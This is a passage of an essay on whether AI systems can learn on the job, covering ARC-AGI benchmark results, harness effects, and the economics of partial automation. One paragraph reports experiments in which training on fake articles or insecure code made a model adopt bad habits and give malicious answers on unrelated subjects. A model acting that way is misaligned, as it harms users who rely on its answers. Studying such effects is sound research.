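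Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become. Written summaries also lose information. The coding assistant Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

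Zvi thinks several of these problems have simple fixes. If four paragraphs of Patel's writing are enough to improve the model's suggestions, Patel could start each session by giving it a collection of such paragraphs. The reason for a change in a program could go in a comment next to the code. Zvi also points out that a model can use tools, so he would expect to get a saxophone played by writing a program for a robot instead of perfecting the notes for the next student.

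Greenblatt thinks simple additional training with a little reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks, but no easy-to-use product offered it. He sees the difference between models and people as one of degree. People notice that something went well or badly and change what they do, and reinforcement learning works in much the same way. Models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work accurately.

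These replies weaken the claim that fixed-weight systems can't serve one podcaster well. But Patel says training a separate model on one person's preferences isn't worth the cost. It would become worthwhile if the model could collect the feedback, set up its own practice problems and run the training, because each new skill would then cost much less. Patel considered this and thought it sounded really hard. Douglas left open whether notes and examples would be enough, or whether the weights would have to change for each user.

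Zvi also objects that training people is expensive. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency, and many employees cost their employer more than they bring in for a long time. He cites an estimate of one hour of learning for every two hours of work, but it came from Claude Opus, a language model, so it isn't strong evidence. But a doctor who changes hospitals doesn't repeat medical school, and Patel's argument is mainly about the small, local part of training, where people still seem to have a large advantage.

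Some of the debate is out of date. In 2025 Greenblatt thought that most useful tasks were limited by something other than learning, since agents couldn't match what a human software engineer does in three hours. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put this figure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. As agents get better at long tasks in general, their lack of knowledge about a particular workplace probably becomes a larger part of what still limits them.

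Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, largely agrees with Patel that learning on the job is important, but expects AI systems to be able to do it sooner. He gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He thinks AI systems will first become superhuman coders and then speed up research on learning. In *AI 2027*, developers add new training every week and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work, until someone finds a better method. Even with daily training, a system could not learn a skill that only one laboratory uses until there were enough examples of it.

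### What AI companies' spending suggests

In his December essay, Patel uses the companies' own behaviour to argue against short timelines. He says that if models will soon learn on the job, it's pointless to spend so much teaching them to use Excel and web browsers, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who infers from the billions spent on expert examples that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have.

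This is decent evidence about what the companies had in 2025, but the dilemma leaves out several reasons to train skills individually. A company that expects its models to learn on the job in three years still wants customers this year. Patel accepts that teaching a common skill once could also remain cheaper than having a million copies learn it separately. And if Barnett and colleagues are right, practising thousands of skills is how a model gets better at learning new ones.

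Some people say companies need skill-by-skill training only to build an AI researcher, which will then solve the learning problem. Patel points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's slides. Paying for that training suggests that the companies expect to need it for the work itself, at least for a while.

He also wrote in December 2025 that AI companies earned about four orders of magnitude less than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He attributed this to the models being nowhere near as capable as the workers. The gap has since narrowed a lot. At the run rate reported in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Anthropic's revenue alone was within a factor of several hundred of those earnings. Revenue is also only a rough measure of capability, because competition can push the price of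 AI work far below the wages it replaces.

### AlphaStar and the value of copying

People who think models learn too slowly often cite AlphaStar, an AI system from DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It started by imitating human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, far more than any professional does, would accumulate about 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

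The comparison is reasonable as a measure of how efficiently each learns, though it leaves out AlphaStar's imitation of human players and everything a person learns outside the game. But it's misleading as a measure of the total training needed, because developers can copy AlphaStar as often as they like, while every new player has to start from the beginning. If one 60,000-year training run taught a skill to systems that replaced all three million workers who needed it, the training would come to about a week per worker.

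Copying also helps systems gather experience. A million systems that work around the clock and share what they learn accumulate 60,000 years of experience in about three weeks, but they have to be doing much the same work. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand would learn less.

AlphaStar also learned in a game that a computer could run very fast, but nobody can run a loan or a cell culture thousands of times faster than normal. Sample efficiency therefore matters most where experience is slow to gather, private or specific to one place, and least for common work that developers can simulate.

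### Missing data and changing work

Some kinds of work leave few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons, and companies keep negotiations over large deals confidential. A factory worker might use a machine that appears in hardly any videos. A system that learns mainly from examples can't learn such work from the internet.

But developers can also collect new data. Douglas suggested that a model pretrained on recordings of "every screen in America" could learn from very different practice tasks. An employer can record its own staff, and some therapy patients would surely consent. Much of the missing data is obtainable but expensive or legally difficult to get, and for sensitive work it could stay that way for a long time.

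François Chollet makes a deeper objection. He argues that current AI generalises very weakly and relies on densely sampling everything it might face, so it never needs intelligence. He thinks this approach must fail because the world keeps changing and nobody can prepare for everything.

He is surely right that coverage will never be complete, but it might still reach most paid work. A bank may change its forms every month while barely changing how it judges loans, and a model that has seen a hundred different forms could probably fill in another. The objection is much stronger for scientists and journalists, whose jobs largely involve dealing with things that are new to everyone. How much work is like this is an empirical question, and pointing out that the world changes doesn't answer it.

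Some sceptics use driving to make the same point. They say that driving is routine for most people, so if AI still needs restricted areas and remote helpers to drive, it must be much further from doing science or management. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, which has often been wrong. They also overlook how much harm a mistake can do, since a driving mistake can kill someone within a second, while an editor can usually fix a bad paragraph.

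### Whether models produce new ideas

In late 2025 some sceptics still argued that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, despite being trained on millions of books and papers. If that were true, it would suggest that models can do little more than reproduce what developers trained into them.

Even then, there were claims to the contrary. Bricken said in 2025 that a system from the research group FutureHouse had read a huge amount of medical literature and proposed experiments that led people to a new drug. But he was giving his impression of a friend's work that had not yet been published.

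The mathematics results of 2026 are much stronger evidence. On 6 October OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts written by a model it hasn't made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

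A Lean check shows that a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is new and whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. They have had almost no time to do this. Still, the claim that models never produce correct new ideas is now very hard to defend, since every one of the checked results would have to be already known.

These results are weaker evidence about adaptability. Mathematics is perhaps the easiest subject to grade automatically, so the results fit Douglas's view that models can reach very high levels of skill wherever the feedback is good. A model could find new theorems after an enormous amount of practice and still take far too long to learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

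### Whether training transfers to new domains

If training on some kinds of work made a model much better at others, developers could cover most jobs without teaching every skill. Transfer within a domain clearly happens. The model that reached 39% on SWE-bench Verified also solved 35% and 31% of two newer sets of programming problems, but these involved the same sort of tools and goals.

It's also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do. In the 2025 interview, Patel raised a study from Tsinghua University, which found that a model without this training could match a trained one if it got enough attempts at each question. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has about a 98% chance of being right at least once in 200 attempts. Training might only make the model more likely to get the answer right on its first attempt. That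 would be very valuable to an employer, who doesn't want to sort through 200 answers, but it wouldn't give the model new abilities to use in other domains.

Douglas replied that the study probably used much less reinforcement learning than pretraining, and that the same kind of reinforcement learning had taken Go and chess systems beyond human knowledge. His examples show that reinforcement learning can create new knowledge within one game, but not that a Go system gets better at chess.

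There is more direct evidence that models reuse what they learn in different contexts. Bricken described how researchers at Anthropic used only text to find a model's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. When a colleague showed the model a picture of the bridge, the same pattern became active. Models also use the same patterns for ideas such as "large" or "hot" in different languages, and larger models share more patterns between languages. This could explain how a skill learned in English becomes available in French. It is weaker evidence on whether practice at accounting improves a model's legal work.

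The effects of narrow training can also spread in unwanted ways. Bricken described an experiment in which researchers trained a model on fake news articles saying that AI models had 52 bad habits. When someone later mentioned a made-up discovery that AIs love giving financial advice, the model gave financial advice in answer to a question about volcanoes. In another experiment, training a model to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A tendency transferred in both cases, but transferring a bad habit is very different from transferring competence at a job.

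The most useful test would train several models on different numbers of environments, then measure how many examples each model needs to learn a task unlike any it trained on. If that number keeps falling as the environments become more varied, the result will support Barnett and colleagues, and each new job will cost less to automate than the last. If it stays about the same, developers will have to pay nearly the full cost of training for every new skill, and Patel will be right about the many skills that only one employer needs.

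## Measuring how fast a system learns something new

A model needs fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task if it already knows something similar, so a fair measure of learning has to account for what the model knew at the start. François Chollet proposed the best-known measure of this kind, and his ARC-AGI tests are the main attempt to put it into practice.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

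Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turned his idea of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills into a formula. It takes account of what the system knew beforehand, its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Leaving out some details, the formula for a single task is:

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The overall score is an average across tasks, weighted by how much we value skill at each one.

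Chollet defines these terms using the shortest program that does the task well enough. The *priors* are the share of that program that the system already contains, in effect, before training. *Experience* is the useful new information that the system receives in training, as a fraction of the same program's length. If one learner gets everything it needs from ten examples and another needs a hundred, only the ten count towards the first learner's experience, even if both are trained on all hundred.

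The *generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training case right. If the simplest rule that fits the training cases also works on new cases, the difficulty is zero. If new cases need a very different rule, the difficulty is close to one.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 at loan decisions, with priors of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needed experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. The second learns slowly and needed experience of 4.9, so it scores 0.09, even though the bank would get equally good decisions from both. (Experience can exceed one because a slow learner may have to receive the same information many times.)

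Extra training data usually lowers the score because it increases experience and reduces the generalisation difficulty. Once the training files include hundreds of sawmills, a simple rule that fits them all will probably handle the next sawmill too. With enough data, the difficulty and the score both approach zero, however skilled the system has become. The same happens if the developers write the answers into the system.

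Chollet gives no credit for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data, because such skill is little evidence of a system's ability to learn. If a woman plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. But a chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers.

An employer might not care about this. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when we only want a system to do a task as originally specified. It becomes inadequate when the system has to handle situations its developers didn't plan for. His formula also leaves out the computing, time, energy and risk involved in learning. He lists these as possible additions, and all of them affect an employer's costs.

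The formula relies on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general, so it is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a system. Chollet doesn't claim that it is the only correct definition of intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficient skill acquisition, though he accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence. For the question of automation, we can treat the formula as a measure of adaptability and leave open whether intelligence involves more.

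### The ARC-AGI tests

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and rely only on ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, shapes and small numbers. This is meant to give people and machines similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

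ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the first test, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2.

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores hardly improved until 2024. Then reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to do much better. In late 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

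ARC Prize suspects that developers raised these scores partly by training models on puzzles like those in the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the real test is new to it. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC-AGI. This strongly suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, though we can't tell from this how much of the score came from that.

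ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and ARC Prize designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

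Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them solved completely the first time they played. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline by the AI's number of actions and squaring the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finishes only the first four of five levels can't score above 67%.

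ARC Prize hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Soon after launch, it made the human baseline easier to match, which raised AI scores slightly. The original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% against it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the revised paper of April, the model's score is 0.50%.

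Scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, rose very quickly after that. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* traces the early rise from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes each screen to the model, sends back the model's action, and determines what the model can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense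 long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal conditions, so differences in score should come from the models and not from the memory software around them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points.

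Astra reached 99.9% when it retained its earlier reasoning. At maximum effort with the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in action efficiency even after AI could solve the games, but now says Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure.

Chollet considers harnesses built for the benchmark unfair, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A bank that wanted to replace a loan officer would turn the memory features on, so the higher score is probably more relevant to automation. The lower score is better for judging how much the underlying models have improved.

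Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, which is odd. A model that needs so little reasoning in a game it has never seen may have practised on many similar games, but we can't tell from the score alone.

Newer models have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Here too, comparing these scores with Astra's requires knowing which harness produced each one.

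ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but repeated that saturating the test isn't proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Learning from context, from notes and by changing weights

When Astra works out a game, it adapts within one session, without any change to its weights. Its next move depends on its *context*, the text currently available to it. As the game's record grows in the context, Astra can base its moves on what it has observed.

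Such learning depends heavily on what stays in the context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work the game out again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of dropping it, raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced by a factor of six. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a similar effect.

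Models can also build fairly elaborate tools within a session. *Schema* (2026) presents an agent that writes programs to learn how an unknown environment works. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, added the rules of combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

Learning of this kind would suit the sawmill case, which a loan officer can settle in a day or two by reading documents and making phone calls. It would also suit a new form or a policy change that someone can explain in a page. But, as with Patel's essays, the model would retain nothing it learned after the session ended, so it would have to learn the same things again for the next sawmill.

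A system can carry learning across sessions by writing down what it found and loading the relevant notes into its context later. The weights still don't change, and other systems can read the same notes.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 37.3 without the manuals and 96.4 with them. Agno, the company that ran the test, also reports that Flash needed only a third as much output with the manuals. Agno makes software for agents, so it isn't a neutral tester. The result shows that one model can pass on what it learned to another, but because the manuals described the same games Flash then played, it doesn't show that the notes would help with an unfamiliar game.

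Passing on knowledge is still valuable at work. A bank could keep notes on which local employers are in trouble, how its manager likes reports written, and what the bank decided about the last sawmill. Notes are easy to correct, and an auditor can read them. They work badly for knowledge that is hard to put into words, as Patel's saxophone example illustrates. Astra's two scores may roughly indicate how much is lost by relying on notes. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes and 98.6% with the adapter's fuller memory. Both figures come from single sessions, though, and an assistant with months of notes to search could lose more or less.

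The third way to adapt is to change the weights. In *test-time training*, a system trains briefly on a new puzzle's examples, often with rotated or recoloured copies, before it answers. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition. The 2025 winners combined it with large amounts of synthetic data and got 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a fairly small model. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) describes another system, SOAR, which trained on records of its own attempts and solved up to about 52% of ARC-AGI-1.

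A system can also change its weights during play. The small network that won the 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.6%. Every language model scored lower when the full benchmark launched, though on different games. ARC Prize describes the network's method as informed search, since it tried as many promising actions as it could to find a winning combination.

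Changing the weights seems the most natural way to learn skills that are hard to write down, such as a biologist's eye for a macrophage or an editor's sense of what an audience likes. But training on new material can damage old skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, or by training a small add-on without changing the main network. Both take effort, and a bank would want to test the changed system again before using it for loans.

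None of the ARC tests measures continual learning. For simplicity, Chollet's formula assumes that a system starts each task without anything it learned from earlier ones, although he notes that one could extend it to lifelong learning. A system can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and retain nothing the next day. To do a job that builds on months of local experience, a system needs good notes or changes to its weights, and the evidence that either works is much weaker than the evidence that systems can learn within a session.

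### Doing every job and learning every job

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, discussed a related distinction with Patel in November 2025. A system could be a finished mind that already knows how to do every job, or a mind that can learn every job. Sutskever had the second in mind. He compared it to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little yet but could become a programmer or a doctor. He also pointed out that humans aren't AGIs in the first sense, since each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning.

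The finished mind must cover all jobs before anyone can use it, while the learner must train in each workplace and will make mistakes as it does. Once the learner has trained, an employer might not notice any difference between the two. The difference would return when the work changed, because the finished mind would need its developers again.

Developers can copy what one system has learned, so a large enough collection of learning systems could also come to resemble the finished mind, except in work that differs between employers.

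Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to drop the term AGI and aim for learning ability instead. They define *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that performance tests can never be complete because the list of tasks keeps growing, whereas learning speed gives researchers a single thing to measure.

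They also say that human adaptability is specialised. Evolution made people good at learning what mattered for survival, such as walking, planning and understanding what they see. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. They say we think our own ability to learn is general because we can't see what we are unable to learn.

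Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

They are probably right about people, but this matters less for paid work than it may seem. Employers design jobs around what people can learn, so human adaptability suits existing jobs well, even if it covers only a narrow range of all possible problems. A machine that adapts differently could learn to predict protein structures in an afternoon and still struggle to learn how people in an office settle disagreements.

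Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to beat generalists, because a system that puts all its resources into one area should do better there than one that spreads them over many. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem is about average performance over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern anyone could learn. It doesn't rule out one system that learns most human jobs well, because those jobs have a lot in common.

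A weakness of their proposal is that speed alone doesn't separate learning ability from prior knowledge. A former loan officer will learn another bank's procedures faster than a gifted teenager. Chollet's formula corrects for prior knowledge, while theirs would give the officer the higher score. The employer would also prefer the officer, so uncorrected speed may be more useful for forecasting automation.

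### What "human-level" means as a bar

ARC Prize's standard of learning any skill as efficiently as a human is very high if taken literally, because people differ and no one person learns every skill quickly.

How an AI compares with humans on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on which humans are chosen. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Bedi uses a human baseline of 95.4 for the same games, and Alberto says that people reliably score above 90%. An AI that scored 60% would be better than the average person by OpenAI's estimate and far worse by the other two. The official baseline for each level also includes only people who were good enough to finish that level.

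Efficiency also depends on what one counts. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the ARC-AGI-3 score includes only actions in the game, so an AI can think for as long as it likes without a penalty. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra learned the games with fewer actions than people did, but cost roughly twenty times as much.

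A bank cares how long a new loan officer takes to become trustworthy, how many bad loans she makes while learning, and how much this costs. The natural standard for a machine is the ordinary person the bank would otherwise hire, who already has some education and relevant experience. The machine wouldn't need to match the fastest human learner, or learn cheese-making as readily as lending. It could also make up for somewhat slower learning by costing less or working at night.

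### From small games to jobs

Performance on these games may be evidence about jobs because a new employee also has to find out how an unfamiliar system works, guess what people want from her, make a plan and change it when something goes wrong. ARC Prize chose the games to test these abilities while relying as little as possible on memorised knowledge. Its earlier tests also have a decent record. ARC Prize says that progress on them signalled the arrival of the reasoning models that later made coding agents commercially successful.

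A high score also makes it hard to defend some strong claims about what AI can't do, such as that models need thousands of examples to learn anything really new. A system with a high score has worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game and won in fewer moves than most people who finish it.

The main reason for doubt is that performance often fails to transfer even between tests that look alike. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) offers one way to understand such gaps. It distinguishes the ability to apply an abstract idea to a new puzzle from the ability to revise beliefs as evidence arrives, and a model can evidently be much better at the first. If learning ability doesn't carry over from still grids to moving ones, we shouldn't assume that it carries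 over from moving grids to work at a bank.

Opus 5's results also suggest that some of the gains were narrow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Witness is a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Witness is one small benchmark, and nothing comparable seems to exist yet for Astra.

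The games are also much tidier than work. Nothing changes until the player acts, a mistaken move can often be undone, and players know their plan was right as soon as they finish a level. ARC Prize's paper argued in the spring that reasoning models could automate only fields where they had enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer was correct. Lending mostly lacks the kind of feedback that ARC-AGI-3 provides. The paper adds that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, which seems too generous to humans, since a good loan officer would reason rather badly about cell cultures.

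Low scores were also a poor indicator of whether a model could do useful work. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on these games, it had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI. Its score was low partly because the harness kept deleting its reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes the difficulty mainly to perceiving the grids rather than planning. If that is right, poor learning was not the main cause of the low scores. ARC Prize disagrees that perception was the main difficulty, because Opus 4.6 scored 97% on one game with a hand-made harness and the same input format.

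The most important difference between the games and a job may be the length of time involved. A player can win at ARC-AGI-3 by learning for eight minutes. A new loan officer has to remember in March what she learned in January and combine it with what a colleague told her last week.

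## How much partial automation is worth

Even a system that retains nothing from one week to the next might handle nine in ten of a loan officer's files. The bank could then need only about a tenth as many loan officers, or nearly as many as before, depending on how the unusual situations are spread across the files and what a person has to do when one comes up.

### The long-tail value argument

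The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Value of the Long Tail* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, that most of the value of automation often comes from handling the last few per cent of cases. He imagines a self-driving car that needs a person to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. He guesses that it would have less than 10% of the value of a car that never needs help, and maybe less than 1%. Most of the value of self-driving cars comes from freeing about an hour of commuters' time every weekday, and a car that sometimes needs help frees none of that time, because someone still has to sit at the wheel and watch.

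Wentworth had met the same problem at a mortgage start-up that wanted to give applicants instant decisions. The company expected to automate at least 90% of the conditions for approval, weighted by how often they came up, and this turned out to be fairly manageable. But most loans had at least one oddity, such as alimony, income from a side job, an unfinished roof repair or an ex-spouse on the title, even though no single oddity was very common. Once a person had to look at the file, the company couldn't give an instant decision, and most of the value of the automation was lost.

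Suppose each file has 20 conditions, and the system handles each one automatically 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it handles all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so 88% of files need a person. At 99% per condition, 82% of files go through without a person. Raising that to 90% of files would require about 99.5% per condition.

Unusual features probably tend to occur together in the same cases, so these figures are somewhat too pessimistic. The sawmill's owners, for example, have both an unusual income and an unusual title, while a salaried teacher may have neither.

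If the system handles 90% of conditions, the average file has two that need a person. If a loan officer could settle those two without reviewing the rest of the file, only about 10% of the work would remain. But Wentworth found that the requirements often depended on one another, especially for borrowers close to the approval limit. One document might be acceptable only if another condition applied, so a person had to understand the whole application to deal with any part of it. In that case, up to 88% of the work remains. The same system could therefore save anywhere from 12% to about 90% of the labour, depending on whether the conditions can be settled separately.

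One person can sometimes oversee many automated tasks, as remote helpers do for driverless taxis. Wentworth thinks this fails when the person has to react too quickly or needs too much context.

A follow-up post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, argues that engineers can't solve the problem by fixing failures as they turn up. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause trouble, the post calculates, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places for a failure to occur. That calculation counts each set of six subsystems many times. There are only about 1.2 billion distinct sets, though that is still far too many to fix one by one. But as a commenter replied, a large number of possible failures doesn't make any of them likely.

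Another commenter pointed out that large technology companies earn a lot from software full of bugs. He suggested that each product has its own reliability threshold. A product that fails 0.1% of the time might get 1% of its potential market, one that fails 0.01% of the time might get half, and one that fails 0.001% of the time might get nearly all of it. The numbers are only illustrative, but the idea seems right. Wentworth's argument is strong for work that tolerates very few failures, such as driving, and weak for work where customers accept mistakes or someone can easily correct them.

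### The labour left over

A simple formula gives the human labour that remains for each case:

labour left = m + qh

Here m is the time a person spends monitoring each case, q is the share of cases the system escalates, and h is the time a person spends on each escalated case. Both m and h are relative to the time it takes to do an average case by hand.

| | m | q | h | Labour left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
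| Escalated cases take the usual time | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Escalated cases take three times as long | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 30% |
| A person also checks every case briefly | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 50% |
| A person follows every case in full | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 130% |

In the last row, automation creates extra work. The 99% car does slightly better, leaving 100% of the labour, because the driver is already watching when the car needs help.

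The value of h is probably above 1. Unusual files often took longer even before the bank bought any software. If the oddest 10% took three times the average, they already made up 30% of the loan officer's work. A person who takes over a file also has to find out what the system has done, and may be out of practice if handovers are rare.

The size of m depends on how reliably the system detects the cases it can't handle. If it escalates the 10% it can't handle, nobody has to look at the rest, but if it approves bad loans as confidently as good ones, someone has to check every loan.

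A system that isn't adaptable could still take over most of the labour in a job if m + qh is less than 0.5. With 10% of cases escalated and no monitoring, this holds even if each escalated case takes almost five times as long as an average one.

The formula also shows when the value of automation depends on handling the rare cases. In the table's second row, handling the first 90% of cases saves 70% of the labour, and cutting escalations from 10% to 1% would save only another 27%. Under the power-law model with a = 1, that cut would take 100 times as much data, so the bank might sensibly stop at 90%. But if a person has to follow every case in full, the bank saves nothing until the system is reliable enough for people to stop watching.

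### Knowledge hierarchies

Economists studied how organisations handle exceptions long before modern AI. In a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. In 1924 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own job, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this model. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a worker with knowledge z can solve the share z of problems. The worker takes the rest to a *solver*. Each request costs the solver h units of time, whether or not she knows the answer, where one unit is the time a worker spends on a case. A solver can therefore support n workers, where:

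h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Since 1 − z is the share of cases that workers escalate, this is the labour formula without monitoring. If the workers are machines that solve 90% of problems, and each escalated case takes a person half a unit of time, one person can support 20 machines. If the machines solve 99%, one person can support 200.

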